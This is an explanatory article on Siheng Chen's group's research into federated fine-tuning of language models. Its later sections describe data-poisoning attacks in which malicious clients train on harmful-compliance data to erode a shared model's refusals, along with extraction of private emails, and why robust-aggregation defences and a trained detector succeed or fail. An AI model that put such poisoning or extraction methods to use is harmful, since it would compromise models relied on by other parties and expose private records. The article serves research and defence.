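# Siheng Chen on federated training of language models and its safety vulnerabilities

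## The case for training language models on private data held by many parties

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which merges them into a new shared model. Researchers first tested the method mostly on image classifiers and other small models, and more recently applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

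Siheng Chen is an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a co-principal investigator at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he works on graph machine learning, systems of cooperating agents and federated learning. Rui Ye, a researcher at the same university, is the first author of several papers on federated language models that Chen co-wrote.

### How federated training works

The participants that hold data are called clients, and the coordinator is called the server. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows the standard procedure, which runs in rounds of four steps. The server sends the current shared model to the clients taking part in the round. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a few training steps. It then sends the trained model back, and the difference between this model and the one it received is called its update. The server combines the returned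 models into a new shared model and begins the next round.

The usual combining rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. It is a mean of the client models, weighted by the size of each client's dataset:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_k^{t}, \qquad p_k = \frac{|D_k|}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Here $\theta^{t+1}$ is the new shared model, $\theta_k^{t}$ is the model that client $k$ returns in round $t$, and $|D_k|$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds. Suppose three hospitals hold 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 examples, so their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they return values of 1.20, 0.90 and 1.10 for one parameter, the server sets it to 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 1.09, and does the same for every other parameter. Other algorithms change a single step. For instance, FedProx penalises differences between a client's model and the shared one, SCAFFOLD corrects the direction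 of each client's training, and FedAvgM adds momentum from earlier rounds to the server's updates.

A client's local step depends on the training goal. Instruction tuning takes a model that can only continue text and teaches it to answer requests. Each example pairs an instruction $x$ with a good response $y$. Training minimises the loss $-\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$, which raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, given the instruction and the response so far.

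Preference training usually comes afterwards. Its examples hold an instruction, a preferred response $y^p$ and a dispreferred one $y^d$; for a harmful request, the preferred response might be a refusal. Ye and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^d \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^d \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

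The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before preference training, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the dispreferred response to the preferred one, relative to the frozen copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Ye and colleagues chose DPO over reinforcement learning from human feedback because it needs no separate reward model and trains more stably, an advantage when many parties take part and a failed run is expensive to restart.

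Sending billions of parameters back and forth every round would be impractical. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the model and training small added matrices, so clients send only those matrices and the server averages them. A frozen weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns becomes $W + AB$, where $A$ is $d \times r$, $B$ is $r \times m$, and $r$ is small. If $d$ and $m$ are both 4,096, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers; with $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536. OpenFedLLM reports that clients train and transmit 4.2 million parameters out of 6.7 billion, or 0.06%.

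### The argument from scarce public data

Ye and colleagues posted OpenFedLLM in February 2024 and published it that year at KDD, a data-mining conference. Language models generally improve with more data, but developers train them mostly on public text, and Ye and colleagues wrote that good public text would run out before 2026. They saw an early sign of this in how many researchers were recombining old datasets or training on text generated by other models. Meanwhile, plenty of good data lay unused because its owners could not publish it, often for reasons of privacy, as with medical and financial records. As evidence that such data is valuable, they cited BloombergGPT, a finance model whose training data spanned 40 years. Few organisations hold enough data to train a model like that alone, so they proposed that organisations train one together while each keeps its own data.

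The forecast came from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the same team at the research group Epoch AI revised in June 2024, four months after OpenFedLLM appeared. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Two findings led to the revision. Carefully filtered web text, which is abundant, can train models better than curated collections do, and models can train on the same text several times without much loss. The new calculation gave a date as early as 2025 only for models trained on far more data than their size requires. At the end of 2026, the original date has passed, but most of the revised range is still ahead.

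Training data is also scarcer in some languages than in others. Stan (2026) reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content worldwide, and that Beijing has a plan through 2028 to build national AI datasets.

A larger problem with the argument than the date is that the forecast concerns pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens. OpenFedLLM leaves out pre-training because it requires heavy computation and does not suit LoRA. Its general instruction-tuning experiment used 20,000 examples, or fewer than four million tokens at that dataset's average length. Federated fine-tuning on this scale does not add to the supply of pre-training text. The better reason for it is that some specialised skills depend on records that nobody will ever publish, which is true whether public text runs out in 2026 or 2032.

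Villalobos and colleagues doubted that private data such as instant messages would be used at scale, citing legal problems and the fact that competing companies control the data. Federated learning may ease the legal problems, but the competitors would still have to agree to build a model together.

### What the experiments found

OpenFedLLM is a software framework with seven federated algorithms, eight training datasets and more than 30 evaluation measures. Chen and his colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a single NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Training took one to two hours per client for 100 rounds. Preference training ran on an A100, a data-centre card. The models are now old, so the absolute scores matter less than the comparisons.

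The best-known comparison is in finance. Ye and colleagues split 10,000 sentiment-labelled examples among 50 clients, five of which trained in each round. Across three tests of classifying financial text as positive, negative or neutral, average accuracy was 0.832 for FedAvg, 0.731 for GPT-4 and 0.722 for a client training alone. They called this the first demonstration that federated learning could beat GPT-4 on any dimension.

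GPT-4, however, had not been fine-tuned for this narrow task, in which the typical correct answer is three tokens long. Most of FedAvg's lead also comes from one test, FiQA-SA, where it scored 0.800 and GPT-4 scored 0.545, below even the older GPT-3.5. FedAvg scored 0.851 to GPT-4's 0.834 on FPB and 0.846 to 0.813 on TFNS, and two of the seven federated algorithms scored below GPT-4 on both of these tests. The comparison with the lone client is more informative because that client had trained on the same task, but it had only about 200 examples, while the group had 10,000.

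Federated training also beat local training in other settings. With general instructions split among 20 clients, the model trained with FedAvg scored 4.650 on the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, compared with 3.850 for local training. Average accuracy on nine medical tests was 0.446 with FedAvg, compared with 0.398 for local training.

For preference training, Chen and colleagues began with a chat model that had no safety training and divided 161,000 examples about helpfulness and harmlessness among five clients. They then counted refusals on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The starting model refused 15.58% of them, a client training alone reached 31.35%, and FedAvg reached 39.04%. FedProx reached only 19.23%, well below local training, perhaps because its penalty slows learning, as the researchers suggest. SCAFFOLD reached 44.81%, and no version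 refused half of the requests. The refusal rate varied by about 25 points between federated algorithms, but rose by fewer than eight from local training to FedAvg.

The claim that federated learning "can always bring benefits" is weakest when clients differ. In one experiment, four clients each held 5,000 examples from a different field. The tests were MT-Bench for general chat, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for code and FPB for finance.

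| Training data | General chat | Mathematics | Code | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General client alone | 4.288 | 0.061 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Mathematics client alone | 4.213 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.420 |
| Code client alone | 4.100 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.511 |
| Finance client alone | 2.213 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.834 |
| All four, with FedAvg | 4.600 | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.805 |

The shared model performed best overall, but the specialist models in mathematics, code and finance each beat it in their own field, so a bank that cared only about finance would have done better by not joining the shared training. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend research on personalised models, which would let each client keep a version suited to its own work.

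All of these experiments used public data, split into pieces, as the "private" data. Chen and Ye's group later criticized the whole field for this, including its own earlier work. *FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) introduced four datasets divided by the real people who had produced them, with between 38 and 747 clients. Federated training still generally beat local training. On real chatbot conversations, FedAvg raised the first-turn MT-Bench score from 4.15 to 4.81. The safety gains were smaller. With preferences from 747 users, AdvBench scores rose from 9.4 for the starting model to 11.0 for local training and 16.2 for FedAvg. Those users had been choosing the better of two chatbot answers, not teaching a model to refuse.

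### The missing comparison with pooled data

Outperforming a client that trains alone is a weak test of federated training. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes the obvious alternative, centralised fine-tuning, in which all owners upload their data to one server. This works well, but privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR are often an obstacle. OpenFedLLM does not compare federated training with centralised fine-tuning, so a prospective client cannot learn from its results how much quality the group gives up by keeping its data apart.

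*Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023), an earlier study of federated instruction tuning by another group, used GPT-4 to compare a federated model with one trained on pooled data. The pooled model scored 142.2 points and the federated model 130.7, which was still higher than the score of any model that a client had trained alone.

The gap is narrower in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), by the company Sherpa.ai, which ran the tests on its own federated learning platform and so has an interest in the outcome. Sherpa.ai divided medical and financial datasets among five simulated institutions. For Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, accuracy on FPB was 0.612 for an institution alone, 0.846 for federated training and 0.866 for pooled training. On FiQA-SA, the federated model scored slightly higher than the pooled one, 0.910 to 0.897. There were exceptions, such as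 a medical model that scored 0.646 with pooled data but 0.527 with federated training. Sherpa.ai used a fixed random seed, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

In most of these comparisons, federated training did better than training alone and somewhat worse than training on pooled data. Whether it beats training alone depends on how much data each party already has. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) tested models that predict sequences of medical events at three institutions. Federated averaging came close to pooled training but gave no substantive improvement over models that each institution had trained on all of its own records. The clients in OpenFedLLM's general, medical and finance experiments held only about 200 to 1,000 examples each, so they had far more to gain from federated training.

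### What the shared model gives away

The proposal also assumes that data is private if it never leaves its owner. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption and finds that the shared model leaks private data. It considers a client that follows the rules of training but tries to recover the other clients' text from the shared model it receives each round. Four clients trained Llama models on Enron emails for 60 rounds, using each example only once.

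In the simplest attack, the attacker gave the model only a start marker and let it write. About a tenth of the resulting texts were more than 90% similar to a training email. In a second test, the attacker had the first 80% of an email and asked the model for the rest. Near-perfect completions were rare but became more common during training, rising from 0.4% of emails in the first ten rounds to 1.5% in the last ten for an eight-billion-parameter model. In the closest 30% of reconstructions, the model correctly reproduced 44 of the 118 names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links that human checkers counted in the original text.

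A model trained on pooled data can also memorise text, but federated learning adds another way to extract it, because each client sees the model after every round. Guo and colleagues exploited this by comparing two successive versions and favouring the words whose probability had risen. In the email-completion test, this increased leakage from the eight-billion-parameter model by 13.4%.

They also tried LoRA as a defence. The one- and three-billion-parameter models trained with it leaked little, but they also hardly learned the data. The eight-billion model leaked more later in training, and the thirteen-billion model leaked almost from the start. OpenFedLLM's model has seven billion parameters, close to the size where LoRA begins to fail as a defence.

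Ye and colleagues recognised in OpenFedLLM that keeping data local does not remove every privacy risk, because large models memorise training text. They suggested differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to updates to hide any one contribution. Experiments disagree about how much this noise harms the model. Ye, Ge and colleagues found that a moderate amount left chat quality about the same, and that federated training with considerably more noise still beat a client training alone without any. Guo and colleagues found that noise reduced leakage but made the model fit its training data worse. Ye, Ge and colleagues measured answer quality and did not try to extract any text, while Guo and colleagues measured extraction and training loss, so neither result establishes that one noise setting can deliver both good answers and resistance to this extraction attack.

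### Bad data and an early warning

The group's later federated work includes *FedGUI* (2026), a benchmark for training agents to operate phone, web and desktop screens, using data from users on different devices and operating systems. Another paper, *FedDQC* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2024), addresses the quality of clients' data, which the server cannot inspect. Each client scores its own examples by how much easier the response becomes to predict once the model has seen the instruction. It then discards the low-scoring examples and trains on the rest, from highest score to lowest. When the researchers deliberately made half of a medical dataset low-quality, FedAvg's accuracy was 0.681. The filter raised it to 0.751, level with training on clean data.

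The filter works for clients that want clean data, but a malicious client can skip it because it runs on the client's own machine. Even when a client applies the filter honestly, it might let harmful material through, because a fluent, detailed answer to a dangerous question matches its instruction very well.

Ye and colleagues had described that kind of client in OpenFedLLM, in a section on robustness and security, before the group built such an attack itself. They gave two reasons to doubt that existing defences would work. First, researchers had tested those defences mainly on image classifiers in which every parameter changes, whereas federated language models train only a small fraction of their parameters. Second, those defences look for abnormal contributions, and an attacker's examples might be harmful yet "logically correct". The paper's example was a detailed answer to a question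 about making a bomb, which looks much like a detailed answer about building a house.

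## How malicious clients weaken the shared model's safety

By June 2024, Chen's group had built the attack that OpenFedLLM had anticipated. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that a few malicious clients can make a jointly trained model answer harmful requests. A malicious client follows the same training procedure as everyone else and changes only its training data.

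### The data and the attacker

Ye and colleagues divide instruction-tuning examples into normal, aligned and unaligned data. Normal data pairs an ordinary instruction with a helpful response. Aligned data pairs a harmful instruction with a harmless response, such as a refusal. Unaligned data pairs a harmful instruction with a response that complies. Honest clients hold only normal and aligned data, while malicious clients hold unaligned data. Unaligned data can come from public safety datasets or be machine-generated.

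The attacker wants a shared model that complies with harmful requests but still responds normally to ordinary ones. There may be one attacker or several, each controlling one client and able to train its copy of the model on any data. Under the threat model, an attacker has no access to the server or to other clients' data, and needs to know only where to get unaligned data. Security researchers call an attack through training data "data poisoning", to distinguish it from "model poisoning", in which the attacker directly edits the parameters it sends back.

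When an attacker poisons a shared model, the damaged version goes to every other client and to anyone who uses the model after release. The attacker also gets a model that the honest clients' data has improved. Someone who only wanted harmful answers for private use could fine-tune an open model alone.

### How the harm reaches the shared model

Honest and malicious clients receive the same model each round and minimise the same instruction-tuning loss. Training on aligned data makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, while training on unaligned data makes it more likely to comply. In the main experiments, the server drew three clients per round with equally sized datasets, so FedAvg weighted each update by one third. If one of the three is malicious, averaging reduces its update to a third of its size but still adds it to the shared model, which every client in the next round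 starts from.

The effect builds up because malicious clients take part often. When three of ten clients are malicious and three clients are drawn at random each round, at least one malicious client takes part in 71% of rounds, and malicious clients outnumber honest ones in 18%. Over 100 rounds, malicious clients supply about 90 of the 300 updates.

Honest clients' updates counteract the malicious ones, but perhaps only weakly. Ordinary chat logs probably contain few harmful requests, so most of an honest client's examples have little bearing on how the model should answer one, while all of a malicious client's examples are relevant.

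### The experiment and its measures

Ye and colleagues ran the attack on Llama2-7B, using the OpenFedLLM framework and LoRA. Seven honest and three malicious clients held 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the clients selected by the server trained for 10 steps each. The honest clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The attack data came either from BeaverTails, a public dataset of responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe, or from a machine-generated set.

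After training, the researchers gave the model the harmful requests in AdvBench and scored its responses in three ways:

- The Rule score is the percentage of requests that the model refuses, judged by searching each response for standard refusal phrases.
- The MD-Judge score is the percentage of responses that a separate language model, trained as a safety classifier, judges to be safe when it reads them together with the requests.
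- RM is the output of a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate the response. Higher is better, and all the values in these experiments are negative.

For helpfulness they used the first-turn MT-Bench score, abbreviated to MT-1.

The Rule score, which searches responses for refusal phrases, is the most lenient of the safety measures. In one attacked model, 43.27% of responses passed this search, but the MD-Judge classifier rated only 11.35% as safe. At least 31.9% of the responses therefore passed as refusals but were rated unsafe by MD-Judge. This can happen when a reply apologises and then complies. None of the measures shows how much real help a harmful answer from a seven-billion-parameter model would give.

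### How much safety the model lost

The table shows the FedAvg results for each combination of honest and attack data. Three of the ten clients were malicious in every attacked run.

| Honest clients' data | Attack data | Rule | MD-Judge | RM | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | None | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | −2.97 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 43.27 | 11.35 | −3.62 | 4.19 |
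| WildChat | None | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 | 12.31 | −2.73 | 4.54 |
| WildChat | Generated | 30.58 | 5.78 | −3.03 | 4.40 |

All three safety measures fell in every combination, and the generated data did more damage than BeaverTails each time. With LMSYS-Chat and generated data, the MD-Judge score fell from 66.15 to 11.35 while helpfulness stayed at 4.19, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would have missed the drop in safety. With WildChat, helpfulness fell by 0.35 points in the worse case. MD-Judge rated most of the WildChat model's responses to harmful requests as unsafe even when every client was honest.

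According to the abstract, the attack can "reduce safety rate by 70%". This makes sense only as a relative drop, because the largest fall in any Rule or MD-Judge score in the paper is 54.80 percentage points, in the MD-Judge score for LMSYS-Chat with generated data. Relative to their starting values, the four MD-Judge scores in the table fall by about 61%, 83%, 72% and 87%, from top to bottom. The closest match to the abstract's figure is the 72% for WildChat with BeaverTails. Readers could easily mistake the 70% for an absolute drop, because the same abstract gives the gains from defences as "absolute improvement". The paper's text also gives the Rule and MD-Judge falls for LMSYS-Chat with generated data as 37.50 and 52.50 points, while its table gives 39.61 and 54.80.

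A single malicious client seriously weakened the shared model's safety. With WildChat and BeaverTails, one malicious client in ten reduced the Rule score from 79.04 to 54.81. Two reduced it to 36.15, and adding more changed it little (38.65 with three and 34.04 with four). Ye and colleagues reported only the Rule score for this comparison, so the loss by MD-Judge's stricter standard is unknown.

Larger groups were no safer when the share of malicious clients stayed at 30%. The attack lowered the MD-Judge score from 55.96 to 11.35 with 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 100. Helpfulness fell by about 0.3 points both times. These runs had 15 and 30 malicious clients, so they don't show how much harm one attacker could do in a group of 100.

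The attack also worked on Mistral-7B, where the Rule score fell from 89.81 to 45.77 and the MT-1 score only from 5.26 to 5.15. When half of each honest client's data was programming examples, the MD-Judge score fell from 42.12 to 7.50. The share of programming problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from 17.07% to 14.63%.

Ye and colleagues also tried six combining rules designed to limit abnormal updates, with little benefit, and proposed repairing the model after training instead.

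### A starting model with no safety training

Llama2-7B is a base model, with neither instruction tuning nor training to refuse harmful requests, so any safety in the finished model had to come mainly from the honest clients' data. In the programming experiment, replacing half of the honest clients' chat data with code lowered the Rule score from 82.88 to 60.00 before any attacker joined, which is consistent with this.

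*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) gives clearer evidence from runs without an attack. It adapts the same federated setting, with ten clients that each hold 500 examples and start from the base version of Llama2-7B. The MD-Judge score was 38.5 when the clients' data included no safety examples and 95 when safety examples made up 3% of the data, or 15 per client. Helpfulness was almost identical, at 4.24 and 4.23. The difference in MD-Judge scores shows how much a base model's safety depends on a few examples held by its clients. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Ye and colleagues because the harmful requests differed.

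The main experiment therefore shows that malicious clients can stop a model from learning to refuse, but not that they can undo safety training a model already has. A group of hospitals or banks might well start from a chat model already trained to refuse, which might resist the attack better.

Later experiments by another group suggest that prior safety training does not protect a model from malicious clients. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) started from four safety-trained chat models that gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of test requests, and a minority of malicious clients still broke their safety. In one case, three of 15 clients were malicious and the rest trained Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on medical questions. The share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer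 rose from 1.3% to 83.5%.

The damage also lasted in a separate test where the malicious clients stopped taking part after the first few rounds. The rate of harmful answers barely changed while the honest clients continued ordinary medical training.

The size of these effects is weak evidence of how a safety-trained model would fare under Ye and colleagues' settings, because Li and colleagues had every client train in every round, for five times as many steps and at a learning rate 20 times as high. Their results still show that prior safety training alone is not enough protection.

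### Repetition on newer models

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B before building a detector for malicious updates. They followed the original data protocol and again used ten clients with 500 examples each, drawing three clients per round. The next table shows MD-Judge scores with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the attack data.

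| Share of malicious clients | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.77 | 96.15 |
| 20% | 20.77 | 66.92 |
| 30% | 14.81 | 44.23 |
| 40% | 7.31 | 39.81 |
| 50% | 7.69 | 24.42 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost almost three-quarters of its safety score with two malicious clients, while it took five for Qwen2.5-7B to lose a similar proportion. But with WildChat and generated attack data, two malicious clients reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 95.77 to 32.31.

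These results also give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Tao and colleagues list the runs without attackers twice, once beside each attack dataset, although those runs don't use the attack data. The paired MD-Judge scores differ by at most 1.2 points and the Rule scores by at most 2.5. Chance variation of that size could explain why Ye and colleagues' Rule score was slightly higher with three malicious clients than with two, but not falls of 30 points or more.

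Helpfulness is harder to compare between the two papers because Tao and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to mark the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 2.72 on MT-1 after honest training on LMSYS-Chat, and scored higher, at 3.18, with two malicious clients. They also used smaller LoRA matrices and shorter texts. The safety loss persisted through these changes, so it is unlikely to be a result of the original settings alone. But both models appear to be base versions, so the repetition does not test a model with existing safety training. It also includes no run with just one malicious client, so the evidence for the harm a lone attacker can do under this protocol is still a single series of Rule scores on Llama2-7B.

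### Publication and reuse

In their June 2024 preprint, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested only Llama2. They listed this as a limitation but believed that their conclusions held for other models. They presented the work that December at a workshop on federated foundation models at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 added the tests with Mistral-7B and with different shares of malicious clients. Chen is its corresponding author.

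The researchers released their code as FedLLM-Attack, and Tao and colleagues built their training environment on it and on OpenFedLLM. Li and colleagues knew of no other earlier study of such attacks in federated fine-tuning, and they called this one "preliminary" because it covered only LoRA and a Llama 2 model. The Mistral-7B results later addressed the reliance on a single model, but the ICLR version still used only LoRA.

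In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the attack as evidence that malicious clients can compromise a shared model's safety, then ask whether careless clients could do the same. Private chat logs may contain abuse or dangerous instructions that their owners never meant to teach a model. Zhu and colleagues gave ten clients training data in which 40% of the prompts were harmful, and used preference training on a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Afterwards, a program that keeps rewording harmful questions until the model answers them succeeded on 77% of its targets. However, the experiment does not represent carelessness very well, because Zhu and colleagues made some of the harmful data by swapping the preferred and dispreferred responses in a safety dataset, which a client with messy chat logs would be unlikely to do by accident.

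## Whether harmful contributions can be caught during training

A server that recognised malicious updates could leave them out of the average. The server cannot see the clients' data, so it would have to identify them from the updates alone. Ye and colleagues argue that comparing updates will not work, because honest and malicious clients teach the model nearly the same thing.

Ye and colleagues contrast their attack with older ones on image classifiers, in which a malicious client might label pictures of cats as dogs. That client's training pulls the model in the opposite direction from the other clients' training, so its update stands out. In instruction tuning, honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer directly and in detail, as in the bomb and house examples in OpenFedLLM, so they call the resulting models "indistinguishable".

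That word is too strong. Malicious updates make the model much less safe than honest ones do, so the two must differ somewhere. It is harder to say whether a server can detect the difference.

### How robust aggregation works

The six combining rules Ye and colleagues tried are forms of robust aggregation, which replaces FedAvg's weighted mean with a rule less sensitive to abnormal updates.

Median takes the middle of the values that clients return for each parameter. If three clients return 0.90, 1.20 and 5.00, the mean is 2.37 but the median is 1.20, so the extreme value has little effect. If the third client returns 1.15 instead, the median is 1.15, and that client's value goes into the shared model. Trimmed Mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Both rules work only if fewer than half of the participants are malicious, according to *Secure Distributed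 On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019).

Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*; computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way at all. Krum gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here $V_i$ is the update from client $i$, and $N(i)$ is the set of $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. The server keeps the update with the lowest score, whose neighbours are closest. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

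DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes a preset number of clients whose updates lie furthest along it. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that attackers who work together will send unusually similar updates. The sixth rule, Residual, gives less weight to values that lie far from a line fitted to all the clients' values.

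All six rules compare the clients' updates with one another. None of them uses known examples of malicious updates.

### What the rules achieved

The table shows results for FedAvg and four of the rules on Llama2-7B, with three malicious clients in ten. Each cell gives the Rule score followed by the MD-Judge score.

| Honest data | Attack data | FedAvg | Median | Krum | DnC | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
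| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 / 25.96 | 48.65 / 23.85 | 55.38 / 27.88 | 55.96 / 25.38 | 46.92 / 25.00 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 43.27 / 11.35 | 48.27 / 13.65 | 50.38 / 16.73 | 49.04 / 12.12 | 41.54 / 12.12 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 / 12.31 | 41.35 / 10.58 | 40.00 / 9.42 | 41.15 / 7.12 | 37.50 / 10.96 |
| WildChat | Generated | 30.58 / 5.78 | 40.00 / 10.19 | 39.04 / 7.89 | 45.58 / 9.04 | 30.78 / 6.35 |

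With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Krum raised the MD-Judge score the most, but only from 25.96 to 27.88. Without an attack, the score was 66.15. Median and FoolsGold left the model slightly less safe than plain averaging did.

According to the abstract, existing defences bring "at most 4% absolute improvement", but the paper's results contradict this. With WildChat and generated attack data, DnC raised the Rule score by 15 points, from 30.58 to 45.58. The largest gain came in a run with WildChat, BeaverTails and only two malicious clients, where DnC raised the Rule score from 36.15 to 56.73, closing almost half the gap to the 79.04 of a model trained without attackers. MD-Judge gains were smaller, but some exceeded four points. The largest was 5.77, for DnC with 100 clients.

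The gains in Rule score overstate how much safety the defences restored. When DnC reached a Rule score of 45.58, MD-Judge rated only 9.04% of the responses as safe. Ye and colleagues understated what the existing defences could do, but they were right that none came close to repairing the damage in these experiments.

To show why the rules failed, they set up ten clients, two for each of three honest datasets and two attack datasets. At round 100 they measured the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarities showed no separate clusters of honest and malicious clients. Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and Residual all gave some weight to malicious clients, and Krum gave none to two honest ones.

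However, round 100 was the last round, and probably one of the hardest in which to see a difference. Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate as training went on, so clients changed the model least at the end. The shared model had also incorporated malicious updates for 99 rounds, so the malicious clients had less left to train into it. A map from an early round might have looked different.

### The problem with three updates per round

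The rules may have failed partly because the server drew only three clients per round, leaving few updates to compare. Of the 120 possible draws, 21 contain two malicious clients and one contains three, so malicious clients are the majority in 18% of rounds. In those rounds, a rule that favours the majority may discard any honest update.

No combining rule can solve this by comparing updates alone. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) call a rule robust if the distance between its result and the average of the honest updates never exceeds a fixed multiple of those updates' spread. They prove that no rule can be robust unless honest updates outnumber malicious ones ($n > 2f$, where $n$ is the total number of updates and $f$ the number of malicious ones).

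Krum's original guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so a server needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker. With three updates and one expected attacker, $n - f - 2$ is zero. The formula then compares each update with no others, every score is zero, and the tie-breaking rule picks the client with the lowest number. A working implementation would have to change the formula or set the expected number of attackers to zero. Ye and colleagues do not report the number they set for Krum and DnC. They probably used a form of Multi-Krum, since they describe Krum as removing a preset number of clients, and it excluded only two of the six honest clients in the similarity experiment.

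A newer proof by Bareilles and colleagues covers Krum and Multi-Krum whenever $n > 2f$, which includes one attacker among three. It uses a slightly different count of neighbours, so with three updates, each still has one other to compare with. But the guarantee is loose. If Multi-Krum keeps two of the three updates, the squared distance between its result and the honest average can be up to about 9.7 times the variance of the honest updates. The guarantee also limits only distance, so a malicious update that lies among the honest ones could still make the model less safe.

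Other results suggest that the small draws are not the whole explanation. When only one client in ten was malicious, it could never be the majority in a draw, yet the Rule score was 47.69 with Krum and 47.88 with DnC, compared with 54.81 for FedAvg. Removing a benign client by mistake does extra harm, because a malicious update that made up a third of the average then makes up half of it. These are single runs, and the pattern is erratic. Both rules did worse than FedAvg with one malicious client, much better with two, and only slightly better with three.

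Tao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from tests on newer models, also with three updates per round. On Llama 3.1 8B, none of the seven robust rules tested raised the MD-Judge score above 20.58. On Qwen2.5-7B, Multi-Krum raised it by 15 to 30 points, depending on the data. The same rule can therefore fail on one model and partly succeed on another, even with only three updates to compare.

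A fairer test would use all ten clients in every round. With three attackers, Krum's original guarantee requires more than $2f + 2 = 8$ clients, so ten would be enough. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent samples from the same distribution, which is unlikely when clients hold different kinds of data. Li and colleagues tested robust aggregation with full participation, though in their much heavier training set-up.

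### A detector trained on known attacks

Tao and colleagues dispute that malicious updates are indistinguishable from honest ones. Their system, Safe-FedLLM, gives the server a small classifier trained in advance on examples of both.

The server trains this classifier before the real federated training begins. It simulates a group in which half the clients are malicious and collects their updates from the first ten rounds, labelled by the kind of client. The classifier uses only one matrix from each LoRA pair in the model's first layer. It takes the change in these matrices since the start of local training, joins the numbers into one long vector $x$, and scales the vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then calculates

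$$s = \sigma(a \cdot \tilde{x} + c)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the scaled vector, $a$ contains one learned weight for each number in it, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the update is malicious. The usual threshold for flagging an update is 0.8. Tao and colleagues built three versions of the defence:

- Step-Level applies the classifier after each of a client's ten local training steps. The client's weight depends on how many steps look honest, and older rounds count for less.
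- Client-Level checks only the final update in each round and averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part.
- Shadow-Level has each client train a second set of LoRA matrices, which the server uses only for detection and never adds to the shared model. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps looks malicious, the client's weight is $(1 - \rho)^7$. Two flagged steps out of ten reduce the weight to 0.21, and five reduce it to less than 0.01.

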